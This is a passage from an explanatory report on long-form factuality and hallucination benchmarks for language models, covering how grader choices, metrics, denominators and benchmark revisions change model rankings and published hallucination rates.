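Chance explains some of this collapse. Assuming precision has a standard deviation of about 20 points across answers, an average over 50 answers has a standard error of about 3 points. The ten remaining models all scored between 84% and 91% on LongFact, so another set of 50 prompts could easily reorder them. More prompts would presumably raise the correlations, but these results can't show by how much.

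### Larger models usually lead, with exceptions

Long-form tests do agree that larger models are generally more factual. *Long-form factuality in large language models*, the 2024 paper that introduced LongFact, found this pattern among 13 models from four families. Min and colleagues' original biography study had annotators check only three systems, too few to test for the pattern, but Song and colleagues reused its biography prompts on more models. They found that precision rose with size from Claude 3 Haiku to Sonnet to Opus, and from Mistral 7B to the larger Mixtral models.

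A larger model can do better on one long-form test but not on another. Llama 3.1 405B was about three points more precise than the 70B version on HalluLens's long prompts. On *FactBench* (2025), which draws its prompts from real conversations with chatbots, the 405B model did no better than the 70B version and sometimes did worse.

*WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) asked 15 models for a paragraph about each of nearly 8,000 people, places, products and other subjects that users had mentioned to chatbots. About half of the subjects had no Wikipedia page. An automatic grader based on FActScore checked the models' claims against up to ten web pages per subject.

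On WildHallucinations, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, at 93.4%, ahead of GPT-4o (92.3%) and the larger Claude 3 Opus (92.1%). In Song and colleagues' biography test, Haiku scored 9 to 11 points below both. Refusals may explain part of the difference, because WildHallucinations excludes them from its precision score, and Haiku refused 27% of the prompts while GPT-4o refused under 5%.

Haiku's lead also depends on the subject. Haiku was six points more precise than GPT-4o on people but slightly less precise on culture, geography and computing. Across all 15 models, the precision rankings for people and computing have a correlation of 0.79 (own calculation). Both subjects used the same grader and prompt wording, so those can't explain the differences. The best and worst models were 36 points apart on people but only 9 on computing, so models are much easier to tell apart on people.

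### Harder prompts

By 2025, LongFact had become too easy for the strongest models, so Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built *FACTORY*, a harder set of about 10,000 prompts. They discarded prompts that Llama models could answer with at least 60% precision, and human annotators then edited or rejected unclear ones. They also point out flaws in LongFact, such as a prompt about the role of the United States in the Treaty of Tordesillas, which Spain and Portugal signed in 1494, before the United States existed.

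Six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered prompts from several tests using retrieved documents. Annotators checked 100 sentences from each model on each test. Most models had precision above 90% on LongFact, but precision fell to about 75% on FACTORY and 60% on its 421 hardest prompts. Answers to FACTORY prompts were no longer than answers to FactBench's hardest prompts, where precision was about 85%, so length doesn't explain the gap between these two tests.

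Harder prompts leave more room for models to differ, but how the team chose them can also affect the ranking. The hardest prompts are ones on which Claude and GPT models had scored only about 50% precision, which puts those models at a disadvantage against models that played no part in the selection, such as Gemini. Sampling error is also large. If each of the 100 sentences counts as one independent observation, a precision of 60% has a 95% interval of about ±10 points.

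Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used one grader, VeriScore, on several prompt sets without giving the models any documents. The table shows precision in percent.

| Model | LongFact | Biographies | FACTORY, hardest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 75.0 | 39.8 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.6 | 26.5 | 22.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 65.3 | 31.8 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0 | 25.9 | 22.2 |
| QwQ 32B | 56.7 | 15.5 | 13.9 |

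DeepSeek V3 has more than 80 times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B. Its precision was about 15 points higher on LongFact and 14 points higher on biographies, but the two models practically tied on FACTORY. DeepSeek R1 beat Llama on LongFact and biographies but trailed it by 7 points on FACTORY. Llama's tie with V3 partly reflects its shorter answers. On FACTORY, Llama made roughly 35 claims per answer and V3 made 49 (own calculation from the published averages), and V3 gave about three more supported claims per answer. A short-form quiz that ranked V3 far above Llama would have predicted their relative precision well on LongFact and biographies but poorly on FACTORY.

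### LongFact near its floor

Error rates on LongFact's object prompts are already so low that the test has little room left to show improvement. Without web access, they were 1.4% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 1.1% for the older GPT-4o, according to OpenAI figures that Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do* quotes from *Nature*.

The drop from o3's 7.9% to GPT-5's 1.4% is a real improvement, since both figures come from the same grader. But the 1% figures aren't evidence of a long decline since 2024, because OpenAI's grader also marked only about 1% of GPT-4o's LongFact claims wrong. Song and colleagues had found about 15% unsupported. The two teams used different selections of prompts and possibly different versions of GPT-4o, but most of the gap must come from the grading, probably from how each team treated unconfirmed claims.

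Differences of a few tenths of a percentage point are weak evidence of which model is better. If OpenAI's grader checked 5,000 claims per model, rates of 1.1% and 1.4% would correspond to 55 and 70 errors. The difference of 15 has a standard error of about 11, the square root of 55 + 70. If these were the models' true rates, a new set of prompts would reverse their order about one time in eleven. Errors tend to cluster in the same answers, which makes a reversal more likely than that.

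A grader can also make as many mistakes as the model it grades. Suppose it catches every false claim but also rejects 0.9% of one model's true claims and 0.3% of another's. If the models' real error rates are 0.5% and 1.0%, the published rates will be 1.4% and 1.3%, and the better model will rank second. The same 0.6-point difference in false alarms would hardly matter on a test where models get between 20% and 60% of their claims wrong.

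Other tests separate models that LongFact can't. According to the article that Human Progress quotes, GPT-5 without web access fabricated or muddled half as many citations as GPT-4o, though it still got 39% of its citations wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* reports that, with web search on and prompts typical of ChatGPT use, GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. A quiz that ranked GPT-5 clearly above GPT-4o would therefore seem to agree with these two tests but not with LongFact.

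### How scoring choices change the order

#### Which claims the grader extracts

An extractor can split one statement into several overlapping claims. SAFE's extractor turned a sentence about Longwood House into separate claims that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums and one of the best in the world. Three annotators who compared lists of claims for Song and colleagues preferred VeriScore's to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgements, mainly because SAFE also extracted opinions and trivia. A model that writes many such sentences can score higher or lower on precision depending on the extractor.

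An extractor can miss a fact spread over several sentences. *VeriFact* (2025) reports that earlier extractors work well on simply organised text, such as biographies, but often miss such facts in other long answers. This could favour models that connect facts incorrectly, because the grader might check only the individual facts.

#### Whether an unconfirmed claim is an error

In Song and colleagues' human check, the claim error rate is 45% if unconfirmed claims count as errors and 2.8% if only contradicted claims do.

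*LLMPEDIA* (2026), an encyclopedia that language models wrote from memory by working outwards from one subject to related ones, shows that the two error rates can diverge as subjects become more obscure. In an audit of about 20,000 claims, evidence confirmed 94% of those near the starting subject but 56% of those farthest from it, and contradicted less than 2% at any distance. A model that wrote about the distant subjects would therefore look much worse than one that kept to familiar ones if every unconfirmed claim counted as an error, but about equally good if only contradicted claims did.

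*LLMPEDIA* concludes that the model doesn't assert more falsehoods about obscure subjects. The audit doesn't establish this, because contradiction rates can miss invented details, as in BeQu. Neither definition of error gives the true rate for these subjects.

#### What evidence the grader reads

Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *FaStFact* that one-line search snippets often contain too little evidence to judge a claim. Their grader reads whole web pages instead, as HalluHard's does.

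Changing the source used to check claims affects error counts more than counts of correct claims. *FactAlign* replaced SAFE's Google searches with passages from Wikipedia and compared the results with the original grader's. The correlation was 0.93 for the number of supported claims but only 0.82 for the number of unsupported ones. The lower correlation matters here because a claim error rate depends directly on the number of unsupported claims.

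Published precision can differ more than threefold even when studies use the same prompts and a similar method. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues measured a precision of 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B on Min and colleagues' 183 biography prompts. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, April 2026) reports 8.0% on the same 183 people. Both studies used VeriScore's claim extraction method, but the first searched Google for each claim, while the second retrieved a set of Wikipedia documents for each prompt and checked every claim against those.

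Human grading is imperfect too. Song's *Advancing AI Factuality via Comprehensive Evaluation* compared how experts in seven fields, crowd workers, and automatic graders judged answers to long-form questions. Crowd workers and automatic graders are cheaper, but both often missed errors that the experts reliably found. If some models make mostly errors that only an expert would notice, these cheaper methods will rank them too high.

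#### Precision, recall or F1

Using a different metric can reorder models even when the texts, claims and verdicts stay the same. On LongFact, the precision and F1 rankings of Song and colleagues' 16 models have a correlation of only 0.54 (own calculation), about the same as the correlation between quiz accuracy and essay precision in HalluLens. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 wrote answers of about ten sentences and ranked first in precision but 13th in F1. GPT-4 wrote twice as much and ranked tenth in precision but second in F1. On biographies, the two rankings agree much more closely, with a correlation of 0.89.

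WildHallucinations also has a stricter score, which gives an answer 1 point if every claim in it is right and 0 if any claim is wrong or the model declines. Haiku loses first place on this score because it often declines. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 share the lead, six points ahead of the next model, although GPT-3.5 was only fifth in precision. GPT-3.5 seldom declined and made the fewest claims per answer of all 15 models, so each answer had fewer claims that could be wrong.

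*Beyond Precision* replaces the arbitrary target K with a list of facts from sources such as Wikipedia, and measures recall as the share of these facts that an answer covers. A language model rates how relevant each fact is to the question and how central it is to the topic, so that important facts can count for more. The figures below are percentages for six models on LongFact, with every fact weighted equally.

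| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 38.6 | 42.6 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.5 | 34.7 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.9 | 30.3 | 28.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.5 | 37.9 | 32.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.4 | 31.8 | 27.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.6 | 44.4 | 30.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ranks last in precision, first in recall and fourth in F1. It made about eight claims for every fact on the list, compared with four or five for the other models.

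Gemini had the highest precision of the six models on the biographies in the same study. Across the six, precision on biographies correlated at −0.66 with precision on LongFact (own calculation), whereas Song and colleagues' results gave a correlation of 0.81 for the same two kinds of prompt. Six models are too few to establish a negative relationship, and four of them scored within about two points of each other on LongFact. But someone who compared a quiz with only one of these two sets of prompts could have reached opposite conclusions about the quiz, depending on which set they used.

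### How grader error weakens a correlation

The LongFact paper reported that SAFE, its automated grader, agreed with crowd workers on 72% of about 16,000 facts. SAFE was right in 76 of the 100 disagreements that were re-examined. Graders like this make mistakes, and even random mistakes make two tests look less closely related than they are.

Suppose a grader accepts 90% of supported claims and 30% of unsupported ones. A model with a true precision of 90% then scores 84% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3), and a model with a true precision of 80% scores 78%. The models are still ranked correctly, but the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 6. The choice of prompts still shifts scores by about as much as with a perfect grader, so it can more easily reverse the order.

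The standard formula for this effect, known as attenuation, is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between models. It also equals the correlation one would expect between two independent runs of the test. (The formula is for ordinary correlations and holds only roughly for ranks.)

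If a group of models has true precision with a standard deviation of 5 points, and chance adds errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, a test with a perfect grader has a reliability of 25 / (25 + 4), or 0.86. The grader in the example shrinks the standard deviation of the real differences to 3 points, which lowers reliability to 9 / (9 + 4), or 0.69. If the true correlation with a quiz is 0.8 and the quiz has a reliability of 0.95, the observed correlation would be about 0.72 with the perfect grader and 0.65 with the imperfect one. Random grading errors of this size weaken the observed relationship but are far too small to hide it.

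The choice of task can have a larger effect. Suppose a reader wants to know a model's accuracy in long texts generally, and any single test measures this imperfectly. The median correlation of 0.66 between Song and colleagues' tasks is then a rough estimate of one test's reliability. Even a quiz with a reliability of 0.95 that tracked general long-form accuracy perfectly would have an observed correlation of only √(0.95 × 0.66), or 0.79, with any one of the tasks.

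Dividing HalluLens's 0.49 by 0.79 gives a corrected correlation of about 0.62 between quiz accuracy and long-form precision, but it also widens the 95% interval to about −0.1 to 1. The correction uses a reliability estimate from a different set of models and assumes that errors on the two tests are unrelated. If HalluLens's Llama graders favoured the same models on both tests, the observed correlation is already too high, and the correction inflates it further.

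Reliability also depends on how much the models differ. Among the ten larger models in Song and colleagues' study, the median correlation between tasks was only 0.14. At that level, even a perfect quiz could reach an observed correlation of only about 0.36 (own calculation).

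## What a published hallucination rate tells a reader

People choosing a chatbot usually see one percentage for its factual accuracy in a launch post or headline, and few read the tables behind it. To interpret that percentage, a reader needs to know what the publisher counted, what it divided by, which prompts the model answered, whether the model could search the web, and who judged the answers.

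### OpenAI's figures from ChatGPT conversations

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it published error comparisons on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. The models could browse the web. A grading model, which could also use the web, extracted the factual claims from each answer and looked for minor and major errors. OpenAI reported these reductions:

| Comparison | Claims with a minor or major error | Answers with at least one major error |
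|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main against GPT-4o | 26% lower | 44% lower |
| gpt-5-thinking against o3 | 65% lower | 78% lower |

The first column counts claims and includes minor errors, while the second counts whole answers and ignores minor errors. OpenAI's launch post used the second, more impressive kind of figure. It said GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error, without specifying that this meant major errors.

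All four figures are relative reductions, so they don't give the actual error rates. A 65% cut could take a model from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%, and the difference matters to a reader deciding whether to check an answer.

The reductions are also larger for answers than for claims, which is odd. Suppose every answer has eight claims and errors are spread at random. Cutting the claim error rate from 10% to 3.5%, a 65% reduction, would lower the share of answers with an error from 57% to 25%, a 56% reduction (own calculation). The reduction is smaller for answers because one that used to have two errors and now has one still counts as wrong. So the major errors probably fell faster than the minor ones, or the remaining errors were concentrated in fewer answers. Shorter answers can't explain much of the larger reduction for gpt-5-thinking, which made nearly as many correct claims per answer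 as o3.

OpenAI checked the grader by having people judge claims it had extracted, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. After reviewing the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. This check doesn't cover claims the grader failed to extract.

The effect of disagreement on a quarter of claims on a comparison of small error rates depends on the kind of mistake the grader makes. If it misses half of each model's errors, a 65% reduction is still measured as 65%. If it wrongly rejects 5% of each model's true claims, a 65% reduction, from 10% to 3.5%, is measured as a fall from 14.5% to 8.3%, or 43% (own calculation). Wrongly rejecting true claims at the same rate for both models therefore makes an improvement look smaller than it is. To exaggerate the improvement, the grader would have to treat the newer model more leniently.

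The figures also apply only to some of OpenAI's customers. ChatGPT has browsing on by default, but OpenAI notes that many requests from software developers don't use it. A company that builds a product on gpt-5-thinking without web search can't assume the 65% applies to its users.

### One model, several correct rates

Hallucination rates for the same model can differ widely, as they do for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All four figures below are for the model working from memory.

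| Test | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | Wrong answers, as a share of the short questions it didn't get right | 91% |
| HalluHard | Mostly claims whose cited source doesn't exist or doesn't fully support them | 69.5% |
| BeQu | Statements that the reference texts contradicted or didn't settle | 61% |
| BeQu | Statements that the reference texts contradicted | 4.1% |

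The last two rates even come from the same statements and the same grader. A company could advertise the 4.1% rate and its competitor could cite the 91% rate, and both would be reporting real results.

A headline can explain what such a rate means. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported the 91% under a headline saying that the model makes things up "when it doesn't know". That phrase gives the denominator, which is the questions the model doesn't know the answer to. Without it, the figure would suggest that nine in ten of the model's answers are false.

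Summarisation tests give much lower rates because the model is given the facts in the source document. The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate* called the model one of the most reliable measured, citing Vectara's leaderboard. That leaderboard tests whether models add unsupported material when they summarise a document. The 0.7% rate does not show how often the model would get a date wrong in a biography written without a source document.

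#### From claims to answers

Publishers also switch between the share of claims that are wrong and the share of answers that contain a wrong claim. If each of an answer's *n* claims has the same chance *e* of being wrong, and an error in one claim doesn't affect the others, then

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

The next table applies this to a 30-claim answer, using three of the biography error rates OpenAI published for its models (own calculations).

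| Model | Claim error rate | Errors expected in 30 claims | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking, browsing on | 1.0% | 0.3 | 26% |
| gpt-5-thinking, browsing off | 3.7% | 1.1 | 68% |
| o3, browsing off | 24.2% | 7.3 | over 99.9% |

So "99% of claims are correct" and "one answer in four contains an error" can describe the same model.

The last column assumes that errors are independent, which is false, though the expected number of errors doesn't depend on that assumption. Errors cluster because a model that has little information about a person is likely to get several things wrong about them. Suppose a model gets 1% of its claims wrong on nine subjects in ten and 28% wrong on the tenth. Its overall claim error rate is still 3.7%, but only 33% of its 30-claim answers would contain an error, compared with 68% if errors were independent (own calculation).

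In theory, the share of faulty answers could be anywhere from 3.7%, if a few answers were wrong throughout, to 100%, if nearly every answer had exactly one error. A claim error rate alone is not enough to calculate this share, although the formula gives a rough upper estimate when errors cluster by subject.

The unclear denominator of Grok 4.6's 1.7% unsupported-claim rate therefore matters more than it may seem. If the rate is a share of responses, about one answer in 60 would contain an unsupported claim. If it is a share of claims, the formula gives a 30-claim answer a 40% chance of containing at least one (own calculation).

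### "Gemini 4 Carbon hallucinates 4.2%"

In November 2026, the website Auton AI News published an article headlined "Google's Gemini 4 Carbon Hallucinates 4.2% on New Benchmark". *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) attributed the figure to AA-Omniscience v1.1, the October revision of Artificial Analysis's short-form test.

The tester's own figures are different. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports a rate of 11% for Carbon. The 4% rate is for Gemini 4 Argon, Google's previous flagship. The Artificial Analysis leaderboard lists the same two figures.

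Voss seems to have given Carbon the result of an older model, Argon. The article describes 4.2% as the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of questions correctly. This closely resembles a line in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which described Argon's rate as the lowest of any model scoring 45 or more on the Intelligence Index, a combined score for many abilities. The article also calls Carbon unreleased, although Google had made it generally available on November 10, as Franzen reported in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (2026).

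The headline also omits the denominator, which covers only the questions a model didn't get right. The table shows the effect for three models, in percent. We calculated the last two columns, which don't account for partially correct answers, and Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | AA rate | Error per question | Error among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
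| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 11 | 5 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 50 | 17 | 21 |

The headline is close to true, but only by coincidence. The article's description says Carbon "hallucinates 4.2% of the time", which most people would take to mean that it gives a wrong answer to 4.2% of questions. The real share is about 4.6%, because Carbon failed to answer 42% of questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of those. A reader who took 4.2% for Carbon's AA rate, which is 11%, would be off by a factor of more than two.

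The decimal place in a published hallucination rate adds no useful information. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 3,000 questions for the test, with one run per model and no tools. Argon did not answer about 1,560 of them correctly, so its 4% rate represents roughly 60 wrong answers, and the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 5% (own calculation). That is precise enough to separate Argon from Carbon, but not 4.0% from 4.2%.

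Other coverage of the same launch varied in accuracy. The headline of *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but Argon's hallucination rate was lower. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) correctly reported that Carbon's rate was higher than Argon's.

Voss's article has a second example of a missing denominator. It cites Stanford's AI Index for the claim that Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22% of complex questions. An earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard gives 22% as the AA rate of a Grok 4.20 model, so the 22% applies only to the questions the model did not answer correctly. If it got half the questions right, it would have given wrong answers to about 11% of all questions.

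#### The same model a month earlier

On September 30, Artificial Analysis reported an AA rate of 15% for Argon. Four weeks later, at the same reasoning setting, the rate was 4%. Wrong answers fell from about 7.5 to about 2 per 100 questions (own calculation), while accuracy fell only from 50% to 48%.

In between, Artificial Analysis (2026) had removed questions from the test that were public or had become too easy, added new ones, and revised those that were ambiguous or had errors. The changes didn't affect all models equally, since GPT-6 Astra's rate barely moved, from 51% to 50%. One possible reason is that faulty questions distort the rates of cautious models most. If 5 questions in 100 had a wrong answer key, a model that attempted half the test would get two or three undeserved errors per 100 questions. Those would be a large share of Argon's errors, but a small share for a model that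 gives many wrong answers.

Whatever the cause, rates from the two versions aren't comparable. On the same questions, Google's newer model, Carbon, had a hallucination rate nearly three times as high as Argon's. Comparing Carbon's 11% with the 15% from Argon's launch would wrongly suggest that Carbon hallucinates less.

### Regulators and outside checks

Advertised error rates can fall under ordinary consumer protection law. In September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. Paxton's office alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it agreed to explain what such figures mean and how it calculates them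 whenever it uses them in marketing.

If a checker finds no errors in *n* randomly chosen items, the 95% upper limit on the true error rate is about 3/*n*. To show that the rate of severe errors is below 1 in 100,000, a checker would therefore have to find none in about 300,000 items. The checker would also have to define "severe" and decide whether an item is a claim, a sentence or a whole summary.

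According to Voss, a Munich court held Google directly liable in May 2026 for harmful errors in its AI Overviews, treating them as Google's own statements rather than as search results. The ruling was based on statements the system had shown people, which would have been false even if its average error rate were low.

Independent organisations can check the products that people use. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, set up a benchmark so that trust in chatbots can rest on evidence "rather than marketing claims" (*A benchmark for AI to build trust*). Its first report, from October 2026, covers 22 questions put to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact-checkers, rather than a grading model, marked the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and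 civic responsibility.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found accurate answers to many of the questions, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current, and several gave a rule for one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied throughout.

An omission of that kind is hard to capture in a claim error rate. Each sentence about the rule may match an official page, so a grader could mark every claim as supported even though the answer would mislead a reader in Scotland. Daily repetition also shows whether the chatbot gives the same answer from one day to the next, which a single run can't show.

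But Full Fact's question set is too small to give a general error rate. Even a chatbot that answered all 22 questions correctly could have a true error rate of up to about 13% on similar questions (own calculation, 95% upper limit). Asking the same questions for ten weeks doesn't help much, because the repeats add no new subjects. The benchmark is better suited to finding particular kinds of failure than to ranking models whose error rates are close.

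### The case for one number

Developers and testers have sensible reasons to publish a single score. Jackson and colleagues argue that a score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones reflects how useful a model is likely to be in practice and doesn't reward bluffing. A fixed score also makes cherry-picking harder, because a company that must report the same measure for every model can't switch from counting errors per claim to counting them per answer when that makes a model look better.

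The order of the models still depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Carbon's net score of 54 beats Opus 5.5's 48 when a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns. If the penalty is less than about 0.6 points per wrong answer, Opus scores higher because it gets more questions right (own calculation).

The choice can even change which model ranks first overall. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index gives a 10% weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and a 5% weight to the absence of hallucinations (100% minus the AA rate). Carbon led the index in October with 59 points to Opus 5.5's 58. The 5% component gave Carbon an advantage of about 2 points (own calculation), so Opus would probably have been first without it.

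An average over more kinds of task tells a reader less about each one. Google DeepMind announced an overall FACTS Score of 68.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, combining results from tests of memory, search, images and faithfulness to a document. It also reported that errors had fallen by 55% on the search test and 35% on the memory test since Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those two figures are more useful to a buyer than the overall score, because a company that never lets its model search would expect to benefit only from the improvement in memory. The remaining 31.2% isn't a hallucination rate, since it pools failures on four different tasks.

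### What a comparable figure would have to include

A headline number does no harm if the publisher lists its components beside it. For factual accuracy, a short table would be enough, like this one for an invented model.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Short questions: correct, wrong, declined | 45%, 20%, 35% |
| Long prompts declined | 4% |
| Claims per long answer | 30 on average |
| Claims contradicted, claims unconfirmed | 3.7%, 5.1% |
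| Long answers with at least one major error | 14% |
| Web access | Off in both tests, then repeated with it on |
| Grader | Model and version, with its agreement with people for each model compared |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval for each rate |

The first row lets readers calculate whichever short-form fraction they prefer. Refusals matter in the long test too, because they can make a model's claim error rate look better than it should. The number of claims shows whether a lower rate came from better writing or only from fewer claims. Separating contradicted from unconfirmed claims prevents a publisher from comparing its own contradicted claims with a competitor's unconfirmed ones.

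The grader's agreement with people should be broken down by model because an average can conceal mistakes that fall mostly on one company's models.

The interval around a published rate can also be too narrow if it treats every claim as independent. In a test of 100 answers with 30 claims each, or 3,000 claims in total, that assumption gives an interval of ±0.7 points around a claim error rate of 3.7%. If errors cluster as in the earlier example, where one subject in ten produces most of them, the interval widens to ±1.7 points, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to over 5% (own calculations). Publishers should therefore calculate uncertainty from the variation between answers, and readers should be suspicious of a narrow interval based on thousands of claims from a few dozen prompts.

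None of this would require new research. OpenAI's GPT-5 card already included much of it, but for the biographies it left out claim counts, refusals, a human check of the grader and any measure of uncertainty.
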